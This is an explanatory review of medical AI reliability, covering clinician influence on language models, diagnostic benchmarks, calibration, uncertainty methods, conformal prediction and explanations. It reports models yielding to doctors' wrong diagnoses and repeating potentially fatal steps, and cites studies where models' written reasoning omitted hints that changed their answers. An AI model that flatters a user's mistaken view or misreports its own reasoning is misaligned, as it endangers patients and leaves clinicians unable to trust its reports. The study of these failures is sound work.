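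A doctor who gets good answers from a model on a few familiar cases has tested it only on the way those cases were worded. A colleague who describes the same problem differently may get a worse answer. Even identical wording can produce different answers, because the software usually picks each word at random, weighted by the model's probabilities.

### Yielding to the user's opinion

A doctor often has a diagnosis in mind before consulting the software. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how much the doctor's view changes the software's answer. They tested 21 variants of eight models on 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, running each case 20 times under each of three conditions. The models received the case alone, the case with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, or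 the case with a flawed list that omitted the correct diagnosis and included steps an inexperienced doctor might take. The researchers instructed the models to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

The expert's list raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and all 21 variants improved. The flawed list lowered it by an average of 5.4 points, with a significant drop in 14 variants. Some of the gain was copying, because the expert's list contained the answer. The harm might have been greater if the flawed list had argued for a wrong diagnosis instead of just leaving out the correct one. The results therefore don't show that clinicians' input helps four times as much as it harms.

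Lopez and colleagues also tested 92 sets of diagnoses and next steps that 28 clinicians had written for six other cases, but only with GPT-4o, an older model. In the main comparison, GPT-4o's answers shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician's list 8.3% of the time without the list and 79.4% of the time with it. The effect therefore isn't limited to lists that researchers constructed.

In a further experiment on the journal cases, the researchers argued against each model's diagnosis. If the diagnosis was wrong, they argued for the correct one, and if it was correct, they argued for a plausible alternative. In the table, "reasoning" means that the model generates intermediate text before it answers.

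| Model | Change in correct diagnoses listed after flawed input (percentage points) | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17.2 | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | −10.4 | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | −1.7 to −4.4 | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | −11.7 | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | −3.9 | 11.9% | 6.6% |

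GPT-4o changed its diagnosis in response to almost any argument. With reasoning, GPT-5 rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis when a doctor disagreed, but it also kept most of its wrong diagnoses when the doctor was right. Weaker arguments sometimes had more influence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to the wrong diagnosis in 42.9% of cases when the researchers gave reasons for it, and in 73.9% when they simply asserted it.

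Some models also repeated dangerous proposals. GPT-4o included 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps from the flawed lists at least once in 20 runs, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at its higher reasoning setting. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs reduced the average share of these steps included across all models from 32.1% to 5.3%, while preserving about 73% of the helpful steps from the expert lists. In tests on three models, telling them that the clinician was unsure recovered most of the diagnoses lost to flawed input.

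Such a model no longer gives an independent second opinion once it has received the doctor's view. Suppose a doctor and a model each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 68% of questions, and their shared answer will be right 94% of the time. If the model instead repeats the doctor's answer in a random half of cases, it will still be right 80% of the time, so a test of its accuracy would show no change. They will agree more often, on 84% of questions, but their shared answer will be right only 86% of the time, and the doctor won't be able to tell which of the model's answers are copies.

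A doctor who asks the model before stating an opinion avoids the most direct form of this. The doctor's opinion may still influence the answer, because the doctor chooses which symptoms to describe, and that choice may reflect a suspected diagnosis.

### How the newest models score

Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) tested 20 models on 900 synthetic patients. Each model received the patient's age, sex, symptoms and history, then listed possible diagnoses and could flag one as dangerous. A perfect model scores 100, and one that flags the same dangerous diagnosis for every patient scores 0. The scoring penalizes a missed dangerous case seven times as heavily as a needless flag.

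| Model | Score | Dangerous cases missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.8 | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5 | 2.5% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.9 | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.2 | 4.8% | 30.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −116.6 | 49.4% | 6.9% |

GPT-5.2 led an earlier edition of the benchmark. The best newer models raise far fewer false alarms than GPT-5.2 but miss about as many dangerous cases. The recent Claude Sonnet 5.5 misses more than twice as many as GPT-5.2. The differences among the top five models are too small to rank them.

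The low miss rates don't contradict NOHARM, because recognising that a patient may be in danger is only one part of a complete plan. They are also probably underestimates. Cortico excluded cases whose correct answer was unclear, and in an audit 27.0% of model answers to the excluded cases were unsafe, compared with 14.8% for the rest. AI reviewers wrote the reference answers used to validate the scoring rules. Cortico also sells software for this kind of triage, and discloses that it used three of the four highest-scoring models to help build the benchmark.

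Long medical records remain difficult for language models. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests models on fragmented medical files like those insurance reviewers read. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, at 43.9%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest completeness score, at 64.8%.

NOHARM's revised version included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, according to Lazarus, and omissions were still the main type of error. The head of OpenEvidence, whose tool was among those tested, objected that the study had not been peer reviewed and that a competitor had been allowed a re-test. These objections mainly affect the ranking of the tools, since omissions were the main type of error across the models.

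*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a physician-led evaluation that found 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patients' questions unsafe. Testing every new model this way takes many hours of physicians' time, and automated grading may not be a reliable substitute. The paper also cites a study by Nasser in which different language models, used as judges, gave absolute scores that agreed barely more than expected by chance (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement).

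Results on diagnostic reasoning are better. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) concludes that leading models can match or outperform clinicians on selected tasks, but notes that most of the studies used simulated or tidily written cases, which do not establish safety in real care. Less evidence exists on whether the newest models still defer to a doctor who is wrong. The newest models Lopez and colleagues tested were from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Cortico wrote a relevant version of its prompt, which stated a harmless working diagnosis, but left it out of the scores.

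## What a model's confidence score can tell a clinician

Clinicians would catch more errors if doubtful answers came with a warning, and many systems already output a confidence score that looks like one. A classifier gives each possible diagnosis a probability, and its confidence is the highest of these probabilities. If a model puts the probability of pneumonia at 10%, its answer is "no pneumonia" with 90% confidence. The score works as a warning only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones, and good calibration does not guarantee this.

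### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. To calculate it, researchers sort test predictions into bins by confidence, for instance 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7. For each bin they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of predictions that were correct, ignoring the sign. They then average these gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the n predictions:

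ECE = Σ (number of predictions in bin / n) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.6.

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.06. All of it comes from the more confident answers, a fifth of which are wrong, although the model's confidence implies a tenth. A model underconfident by six percentage points on every prediction would have the same ECE, so a doctor can't tell from the ECE alone whether to trust the model less or more than its confidence scores suggest.

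*An early evaluation of MedSigLIP in thyroid cytology* notes that there is no universal threshold for a good expected calibration error (ECE), but that medical imaging researchers have used 0.05 as a practical benchmark. The four image models it compared had ECEs from 0.025 to 0.082. Studies often don't report calibration at all. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that recognise the standard views in a pregnancy scan, and only 19 reported any measure of it.

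### Correcting overconfidence

Neural networks tend to be overconfident because of how they are trained. Training reduces a penalty, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. Raising that probability from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010, so training keeps pushing probabilities towards 1 even after the network classifies almost every training example correctly. On new patients, the network produces similarly extreme probabilities but is wrong more often.

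Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that larger networks made fewer errors but were worse calibrated. One network with 110 layers, which sorted photographs into 100 categories, had an ECE of 16.5%. They reduced it to 1.3% with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number T before converting them into probabilities. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the raw scores, then:

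probability of diagnosis k = exp(zₖ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T), summed over all diagnoses j

With two possible diagnoses, a T of 2 takes the square root of the odds. Odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so a confidence of 90% falls to 75%, and one of 99% falls to about 91%. Developers choose the T that best fits the known outcomes of patients whose data they kept out of training. In the fetal ultrasound review, temperature scaling reduced ECE by a median of 56% in the 11 studies that used it.

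Temperature scaling never changes which diagnosis comes first, so it doesn't correct any wrong diagnoses. In a model with two diagnoses, it also keeps patients in the same order of confidence, so a wrong answer that scored higher than most of the right ones will still do so after scaling.

To build an ensemble, developers train the same network several times from different random starting weights and average the resulting models' probabilities. The models may agree on familiar images and disagree on others, like the ten retinal models that D'Amour and colleagues trained. If three models give a diagnosis probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the ensemble's probability is 0.75, and the spread is a further sign of doubt.

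Bayesian methods apply the same idea to every possible setting of the weights, W. They average the predictions for a patient x over all settings, weighted by how probable each one is given the training data D:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W) p(W | D) dW

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it. Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units, makes a prediction, and repeats this many times. Variational inference replaces the true distribution of the weights with a simpler one.

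Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, show what such methods add to a single probability. They trained a simple model on each of 1,000 random resamples of a heart-disease data set. One patient's predicted risk averaged 55% across the models, with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points. Another's averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 15.3 points. The second patient's prediction depended much more on which people happened to be in the training data, so a doctor might want another test before acting on it.

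### Calibration under distribution shift

Developers usually calibrate a model on patients like those it was trained on. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured how calibration changes when the data change. They trained classifiers on two collections of everyday photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. The table gives the median expected calibration error (ECE) across the distorted test sets, and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the sets exceeded.

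| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | not tested | not tested |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

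Every method got worse as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling worked well for small distortions but not large ones, probably because it applies the same T to a sharp image and a badly blurred one. Ensembles did best, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten, though they took five times as much computation as one. But on a data set of online advertisements with scrambled entries, the ensemble's median ECE (0.100) was no better than that of an uncorrected model (0.097), and temperature scaling made calibration worse (0.113). A hospital therefore can't assume that the method that works best on photographs will work well on its blood results.

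Newer medical results also show calibration getting worse under shift. In the fetal ultrasound review, the median ECE was 0.08 on images from the original source and 0.17 after a change such as a different make of scanner or a different stage of pregnancy. Both medians come from few studies, possibly not the same ones. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) notes that calibration may worsen even when a model still ranks patients usefully. Doctors would then see a confidence score of 90% for patients on whom the model is right much less often.

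### Confident mistakes in a well-calibrated model

Calibration can also be poor for one group of patients without any shift. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence for each of 60 patients, 50 with a common form of a disease and 10 with a rare one. It is right for 49 of the 50 and 5 of the 10. That makes 54 out of 60, or 90%, so these patients add nothing to the ECE. But the clinician sees 90% for every patient, when the model's answer is 98% likely to be right for one with the common form and only 50% likely for one with the rare form.

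In *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, Kelly (2026) recommends checking calibration separately in each clinically relevant group, but acknowledges that some groups will be too small. For example, five correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 19% and 81%. Doctors therefore often lack a precise figure for the groups where they most need a separate one.

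A clinician can learn little about individual errors from a low expected calibration error (ECE), as a recent brain-scan study shows. In *From Classification to Clinical Trust*, Pagonis, Plomaritis and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell glioma, a malignant tumour that needs urgent treatment, from meningioma, which doctors commonly manage less aggressively. They used a training method that discourages extreme probabilities. On 450 patients held back from training, the network was right 96% of the time and its ECE was 0.0165, well below the 0.05 benchmark.

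| Confidence | Patients | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 435 | 420 | 15 | 96.6% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 15 | 11 | 4 | 73% |
| Below 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The confidence score is informative, since errors were about eight times as frequent below 0.9 as above it. But a radiologist who double-checked only the scans that scored below 0.9 would find just 4 of the 19 errors. In 16 of the 19, the network mistook a glioma for a meningioma, which could delay urgent treatment.

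The 15 confident errors aren't a failure of calibration. A model that is right about 97% of the time at a given level of confidence would make about 13 errors in 435 patients at that level. When nearly all predictions have high confidence, most errors will have it too. Some of the misclassified tumours were atypical, such as a glioma along the outer border of the brain, where meningiomas usually grow. *Robust slice-level stroke classification in non-contrast head CT via structural consistency regularization* similarly found that most confident errors occurred on images with weak or ambiguous evidence, where a doctor might have expected low confidence.

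Confidence separates right from wrong answers better in some tasks than in others. Researchers test this by removing the least confident predictions step by step and recording the error rate among the rest. The best systems in the fetal ultrasound review had an error rate below 1% on the most confident 80% of images. *MLHNet-Lung* (Hanif, Ahmed and Raza, 2026) reports an average confidence of 0.963 for correct classifications of lung CT images and 0.475 for wrong ones, with only six errors above 0.70. But it also gives an accuracy of 97.3% for predictions with a confidence of 0.80 or more. Most of the 1,300 test images fell in that range, which implies at least 17 errors there and conflicts with the figure of six.

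### Noisy outcomes and unfamiliar patients

A model may give a patient a 50% probability of disease for two different reasons. The training data may contain a thousand similar patients, half of whom developed the disease. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the measurements or the outcome. Adding more patients to the training data won't reduce it, although a further test on the patient might. Alternatively, the data may contain hardly any similar patients, so the model has little basis for any figure. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data on such patients would reduce it. The 50% is a fair estimate of the patient's risk in the first case, but the doctor would do better to ignore it in the second.

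Ensembles can help to tell these apart. Researchers measure the uncertainty of a probability as its entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is highest, at 1 bit, when the probability is 50%. The total splits into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + disagreement between members

If two models in an ensemble both give a patient a 50% risk, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, and none of it comes from disagreement between them. If one gives 10% and the other 90%, the average risk is still 50% and the total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but 0.53 bits now come from disagreement. This suggests that the training data included too few similar patients. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a comparison of four methods in which ensembles were best at separating this kind of uncertainty from the rest.

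Epistemic uncertainty should be high for a patient unlike anyone in the training data, so developers also use it to detect unfamiliar inputs. The software flags an input when its uncertainty, or its distance from the training data, exceeds a threshold. Kompa and colleagues give the example of a model that locates organs on a scan, which would be highly uncertain about a patient whose organs are mirrored.

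Ovadia and colleagues found that networks can give confident answers about inputs unlike their training data. When they gave letters to networks trained on handwritten digits, most methods produced confident answers. In a test closer to medicine, they trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA, then added sequences from 60 other classes to the test data. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

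A classifier learns only a boundary between the categories in its training data, and its confidence usually rises with distance from that boundary. Suppose every patient in the training data had a blood value between 1 and 5, and disease was more common above 3. A simple model will give a patient with a value of 50 a probability of disease close to 100%, although it has no data on such patients and the reading may be a machine fault. The models in an ensemble may all extrapolate in the same direction and therefore agree.

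A detector of unfamiliar patients can also miss someone whose unusual feature doesn't affect the values it measures. If a network responds mainly to one texture in the lungs, an X-ray of an unfamiliar disease with the same texture will produce ordinary values inside the network. Members of an ensemble that have learned the same shortcut will agree because of it. *Trust Issues* (2020) concludes that uncertainty estimates also fail to reliably detect unfamiliar patients in tables of medical data.

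Tests may overstate how well detectors recognize unfamiliar cases. *UQMIA* (2026), a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging, creates its unfamiliar examples by corrupting and transforming X-rays. This gives researchers a controlled comparison, but a distorted image is probably easier to detect than a clear image of a disease that was missing from the training data. Lowering the detector's threshold would flag more unfamiliar patients, but also more ordinary ones.

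### Scores for unreliable predictions

Most of these methods require access to the model or its training data, which hospitals often lack. Myers, Ng and colleagues designed an unreliability score that needs only the model's predictions and summary statistics of the training data (*Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models*, 2020). They use the statistics to build an alternative model and measure how far its prediction for a patient differs from the original model's. They reason that if two models based on the same data disagree about a patient, the data are insufficient for a dependable prediction.

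The researchers tested the unreliability score on GRACE, a widely used estimate of the risk of dying within six months of a heart attack or a related emergency, with data from more than 40,000 patients. *Toward Clinically Useful AI*, their own summary of the work, reports that among the 1% of patients with the highest unreliability scores, GRACE ranked patients by risk little better than random guessing and underestimated their risk of death. An existing alternative, which measures how close a patient is to patients with each outcome in the training data, did not find a group in which GRACE ranked patients worse.

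The score can identify a small group of patients for whom the model predicts poorly, but not which individual predictions are wrong. When Myers and colleagues compared the less reliable half of patients with the other half, the model was less accurate in the less reliable half, by a statistically significant but modest amount. A second model, which predicted strokes in hospital, also ranked patients less accurately in the flagged 1%, but the increase in average error was not significant. A flag gives a doctor good reason to disregard the GRACE estimate, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the estimate is right.

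### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers, and it guarantees how often the set will contain the true one. It works with almost any model, even a badly calibrated one. For a model that chooses between several diagnoses, a common version has these steps:

1. Set aside n patients with known diagnoses whom the developers did not use for training.
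2. Run the model on each of them and calculate a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly on that patient.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α, such as 10%.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
5. For a new patient, include every diagnosis for which 1 minus the model's probability is no higher than the threshold.

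With 99 patients and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. Suppose it is 0.7. The set for a new patient then includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives pneumonia 92%, the set contains only pneumonia. If it gives pneumonia 45%, heart failure 35% and a blood clot 20%, the set contains the first two. If no diagnosis reaches 30%, the set is empty, and the doctor can see that the model has no good answer.

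If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. This guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the sets will be larger. In the fetal ultrasound review, the sets were larger for low-quality images.

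The 90% is an average over patients. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have common conditions and 100 have rare ones, and the sets contain the true diagnosis for 95% of the common cases and 45% of the rare ones. The sets are then right for 855 patients with common conditions and 45 with rare ones, or 900 in total. The method meets its 90% guarantee, yet the sets omit the true diagnosis for more than half of the patients with rare conditions. Kompa and colleagues compare this to the difference between the average five-year survival for a type of cancer and a prediction based on one patient's own features.

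Doctors would prefer a guarantee for each patient, meaning that for any patient data x, the set contains the true diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − α. Kompa and colleagues cite a proof that this is impossible in general without assumptions about how the data are distributed, unless the method does something useless like listing every possible diagnosis for everyone. Hardly any two patients have exactly the same age, blood results and scans, so the calibration data contain nobody identical to the new patient. The data therefore don't show whether people with exactly those features have quite different outcomes from similar people.

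Developers can obtain a weaker guarantee by calculating a separate threshold for each group, such as children and adults. An error rate of 10% then requires at least nine calibration patients in every group, and far more for a stable threshold. Each patient's group must also be recorded, and it must be known before the diagnosis. Distribution shift can undermine the guarantee, which assumes that new patients come from the same population as the calibration patients. Kompa and colleagues mention an extension for cases where the mix of patients changes but the relation between their data and their diagnoses stays the same. A hospital with a new scanner or a new definition of sepsis may not meet that condition.

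### Language models' stated confidence

When a doctor asks a language model how sure it is, the model generates a figure such as 90% in the same way as the rest of its text, without any check on how often similar answers have been right. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* compared models' stated confidence with the accuracy of their answers about radiology. The highest correlation was 0.124, so confidence accounted for at most about 1.5% of the variation in accuracy. The models expressed high confidence in 88.4% of the answers graded as errors. The share was 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 93.8% for GPT-4o mini and 100% for Grok.

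These Claude and GPT models are several generations old, so the results may not apply to current ones. The differences between models also suggest that training can change how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Until someone has checked that match for a particular model on similar medical questions, a doctor has no basis for treating "90% sure" as a probability.

Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. The three conflicting birthdays that Kalai and colleagues obtained would have failed this check. Medical answers are harder to compare because two paragraphs can recommend the same treatment in different words, so the software needs a way to tell whether they mean the same thing. In the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of 20 runs removed about five-sixths of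 the dangerous steps copied from flawed lists, but it also removed about a quarter of the helpful steps from expert lists.

Agreement between repeated answers measures how consistent a model is, not whether it is right. If a wrong dose is common in the training text, the model may give it ten times out of ten. Repeating the question is also a poor way to catch omissions, because all ten answers can agree while leaving out the same blood test. Omissions made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study.

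## What explanations reveal about errors

A confidence score gives a doctor no reason to accept or reject a diagnosis, so developers often add an explanation. It may be a coloured overlay on a scan, a list of the measurements that raised a patient's risk, or a paragraph of reasoning. An explanation can expose an error only if it looks different when the answer is wrong. Researchers also want it to be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what the model computed.

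*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that no explanation of a complex model can be completely faithful. An explanation that reproduced every step would be as hard to understand as the model, so any usable explanation leaves something out. This is true of all summaries, and a partial explanation can still be useful if it includes the one fact the doctor needs, such as that the model responded to a letter in the corner of an X-ray.

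### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the output. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The most common method was Grad-CAM, used in 20 of them. It works in three steps:

1. The last image-processing layer of the network produces a set of coarse grids. Each grid has high values where the image contains a certain pattern.
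2. The software calculates how much the score for a diagnosis, say pneumonia, would rise if the values in a grid rose slightly. The average is that grid's weight.
3. It multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the results, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the image.

heat at a location = max(0, Σ weight of grid k × value of grid k at that location)

If two grids have values of 2 and 1 at some location, and weights of 0.5 and −0.3, the heat there is 0.7. Because negative totals become zero, the map doesn't show regions that counted against pneumonia. The map is also blurry because a 7 × 7 grid stretched over an image 224 pixels wide has cells 32 pixels across.

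*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed its ability to classify images. A map that depends on what the network learned should then change too. Grad-CAM's maps did, but those from guided backpropagation stayed much the same and resembled the output of a program that only traces edges. A radiologist might find such a map convincing because it outlines the organs, even though a network that had learned nothing would produce a similar one.

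Doctors' ratings don't detect this problem. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), six neurosurgeons rated how closely the highlighted areas matched their own clinical judgement. Such ratings measure plausibility, and a plausible map can be unfaithful. If a model uses a shortcut, a faithful map should look implausible, so developers who choose the highest-rated method may discard the one that would have exposed the shortcut.

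Even a faithful heat map shows only which parts of an image influenced the model's output, not how they affected it. If a COVID-19 model responds to a laterality marker, the highlighted area may lie outside the lungs, and a doctor can see that something is wrong. But the brain-scan network described earlier misclassified some gliomas as meningiomas, and a heat map for one of those errors could highlight the tumour, just as it would for a correct diagnosis.

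### Feature contributions

For models that use measurements instead of images, a common explanation is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). It divides the output among the patient's features, using a method from game theory for sharing a payment among people who earned it together. Suppose a sepsis model gives the average patient a risk of 10%. For one patient, it would give 20% from temperature alone, 14% from heart rate alone, and 40% from both. How much each feature adds depends on which is considered first, so SHAP averages over the possible orders. The table shows the additions in percentage points.

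| Order | Temperature adds | Heart rate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature first | 10 | 20 |
| Heart rate first | 26 | 4 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 18 | 12 |

The two SHAP values add up to 30 points, the difference between this patient's risk and the average. With 20 features there are more than a million combinations of features, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample. It also has to simulate a missing feature, often by substituting values from other patients, which can create sets of values that no real patient has.

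The SHAP values add up to the model's output whether or not the output is right. If the high temperature came from a faulty thermometer, temperature would still contribute 18 points. A nurse who knew about the thermometer could discount the alert, so SHAP can help when the clinician has information about an input that the model lacks. It helps less when every measurement is correct and the model weights them badly, because the clinician would need to know the right weights.

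SHAP values also don't show how features act together. In the example, temperature alone adds 10 points, heart rate alone adds 4, and having both adds another 16, which SHAP splits equally between them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used a related method that reports such joint effects separately. Its model recommended insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes.

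In a study by He and colleagues, some of the explanations contradicted medical knowledge. One patient's lunchtime insulin had been cut from 6 units to 3, and his blood glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The explanation treated this combination as a reason to lower the next dose, when it should have been a reason to raise it. The researchers added constraints to the explanation method so that its output agreed with medical guidelines. Three specialists then judged 74.3% of the explanation items fully correct, up from 52.5%.

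But the constraints changed only the explanations, not the model that recommended the doses. If the original explanation was an inaccurate estimate of the model's reasoning, the constraints may have improved it. If the model really did lower the dose for the wrong reason, the constraints hid a flaw doctors would have wanted to know about. We can't tell which happened from the specialists' ratings, because the specialists compared the explanations with medical knowledge and not with the model's calculations.

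### A language model's written reasoning

When a language model explains an answer it has already given, it will probably produce a justification that fits, because it is continuing a text that contains the answer. In a chain-of-thought explanation, the model writes its reasoning before the answer, and that reasoning influences the answer because each new word depends on the words before it. But calculations inside the network that never appear in the text can also influence the answer.

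Researchers can test whether a model's explanation leaves out what influenced its answer by adding something to a question that changes the answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested models trained to reason at length by inserting hints into questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39% of the time.

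Newer models have replaced these, and the tests didn't use doctors' questions about patients, so the percentages may not apply to current clinical tools. But the same thing could happen in medicine. A model that adopted a doctor's mistaken diagnosis, as some did in the experiments by Lopez and colleagues, might cite only the patient's symptoms to justify it.

An advantage of written reasoning over a heat map is that a doctor can check its claims without knowing whether the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. If the text cites a mass in the left kidney as evidence, the doctor can look at the kidney. But these checks don't show what the text leaves out.

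### Heat maps and biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model with a known flaw. The researchers recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two patients without AI and six with AI predictions, three of which came from a deliberately biased model. About half of the participants also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

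Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations reduced the harm by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a reduction at the upper end of that interval would leave more than a third of the harm.

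These errors should have been easy to spot. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Some clinicians may not have known how to read the images. Those who did could dismiss the model's evidence, but a bad reason for diagnosing pneumonia doesn't show that the patient doesn't have it. They still had to make their own diagnosis, with the model's prediction in mind.

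Jin and colleagues (2024) tested an ordinary model with 35 neurosurgeons, in a study that Ud Din and colleagues rate as having a low risk of bias. Each neurosurgeon graded gliomas on 25 brain scans, first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map. The second gain was not significant and amounts to about seven of 875 readings. Of the changes the explanations prompted, 31% were incorrect.

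Other results in the review are similar. In an emergency department, 45 doctors used a COVID-19 model with heat maps during routine work and did not change their diagnoses. In an experiment with 92 radiologists who made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions. Twenty-eight clinicians in another study diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed.

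Clinicians tend to like explanations, and 24 of the 33 studies in the review that measured trust directly found that explanations increased it. Only six of the review's 51 studies directly tested whether explanations made clinicians safer when the AI was wrong, and just two of those had clearly positive results. The evidence is weak both for and against explanations, since the median study had ten clinicians.

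### Written explanations in radiology

Text might succeed where heat maps fail, because it can give reasons as well as locations. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this in a preregistered experiment, meaning that they published their hypotheses in advance. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose the same 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two scans. A control group worked without AI. The other groups received one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, errors included:

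- The standard output gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation.
- The differential diagnosis listed five possibilities in order of likelihood, each with a short justification.
- The chain-of-thought explanation set out the reasoning step by step before reaching one diagnosis.

The table shows how each group's accuracy differed from the control group's over all 20 cases. The last column shows actual accuracy on the comparable cases, meaning those where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three.

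| Group | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Difference from control (points) | Accuracy on comparable cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24 | – | – | 77.6% |
| Standard output | 24 | 75% | +5.0 (not significant) | 89.6% |
| Differential diagnosis | 30 | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for all five | +2.5 (not significant) | 95.8% |
| Chain of thought | 23 | 80% | +12.2 | 94.0% |

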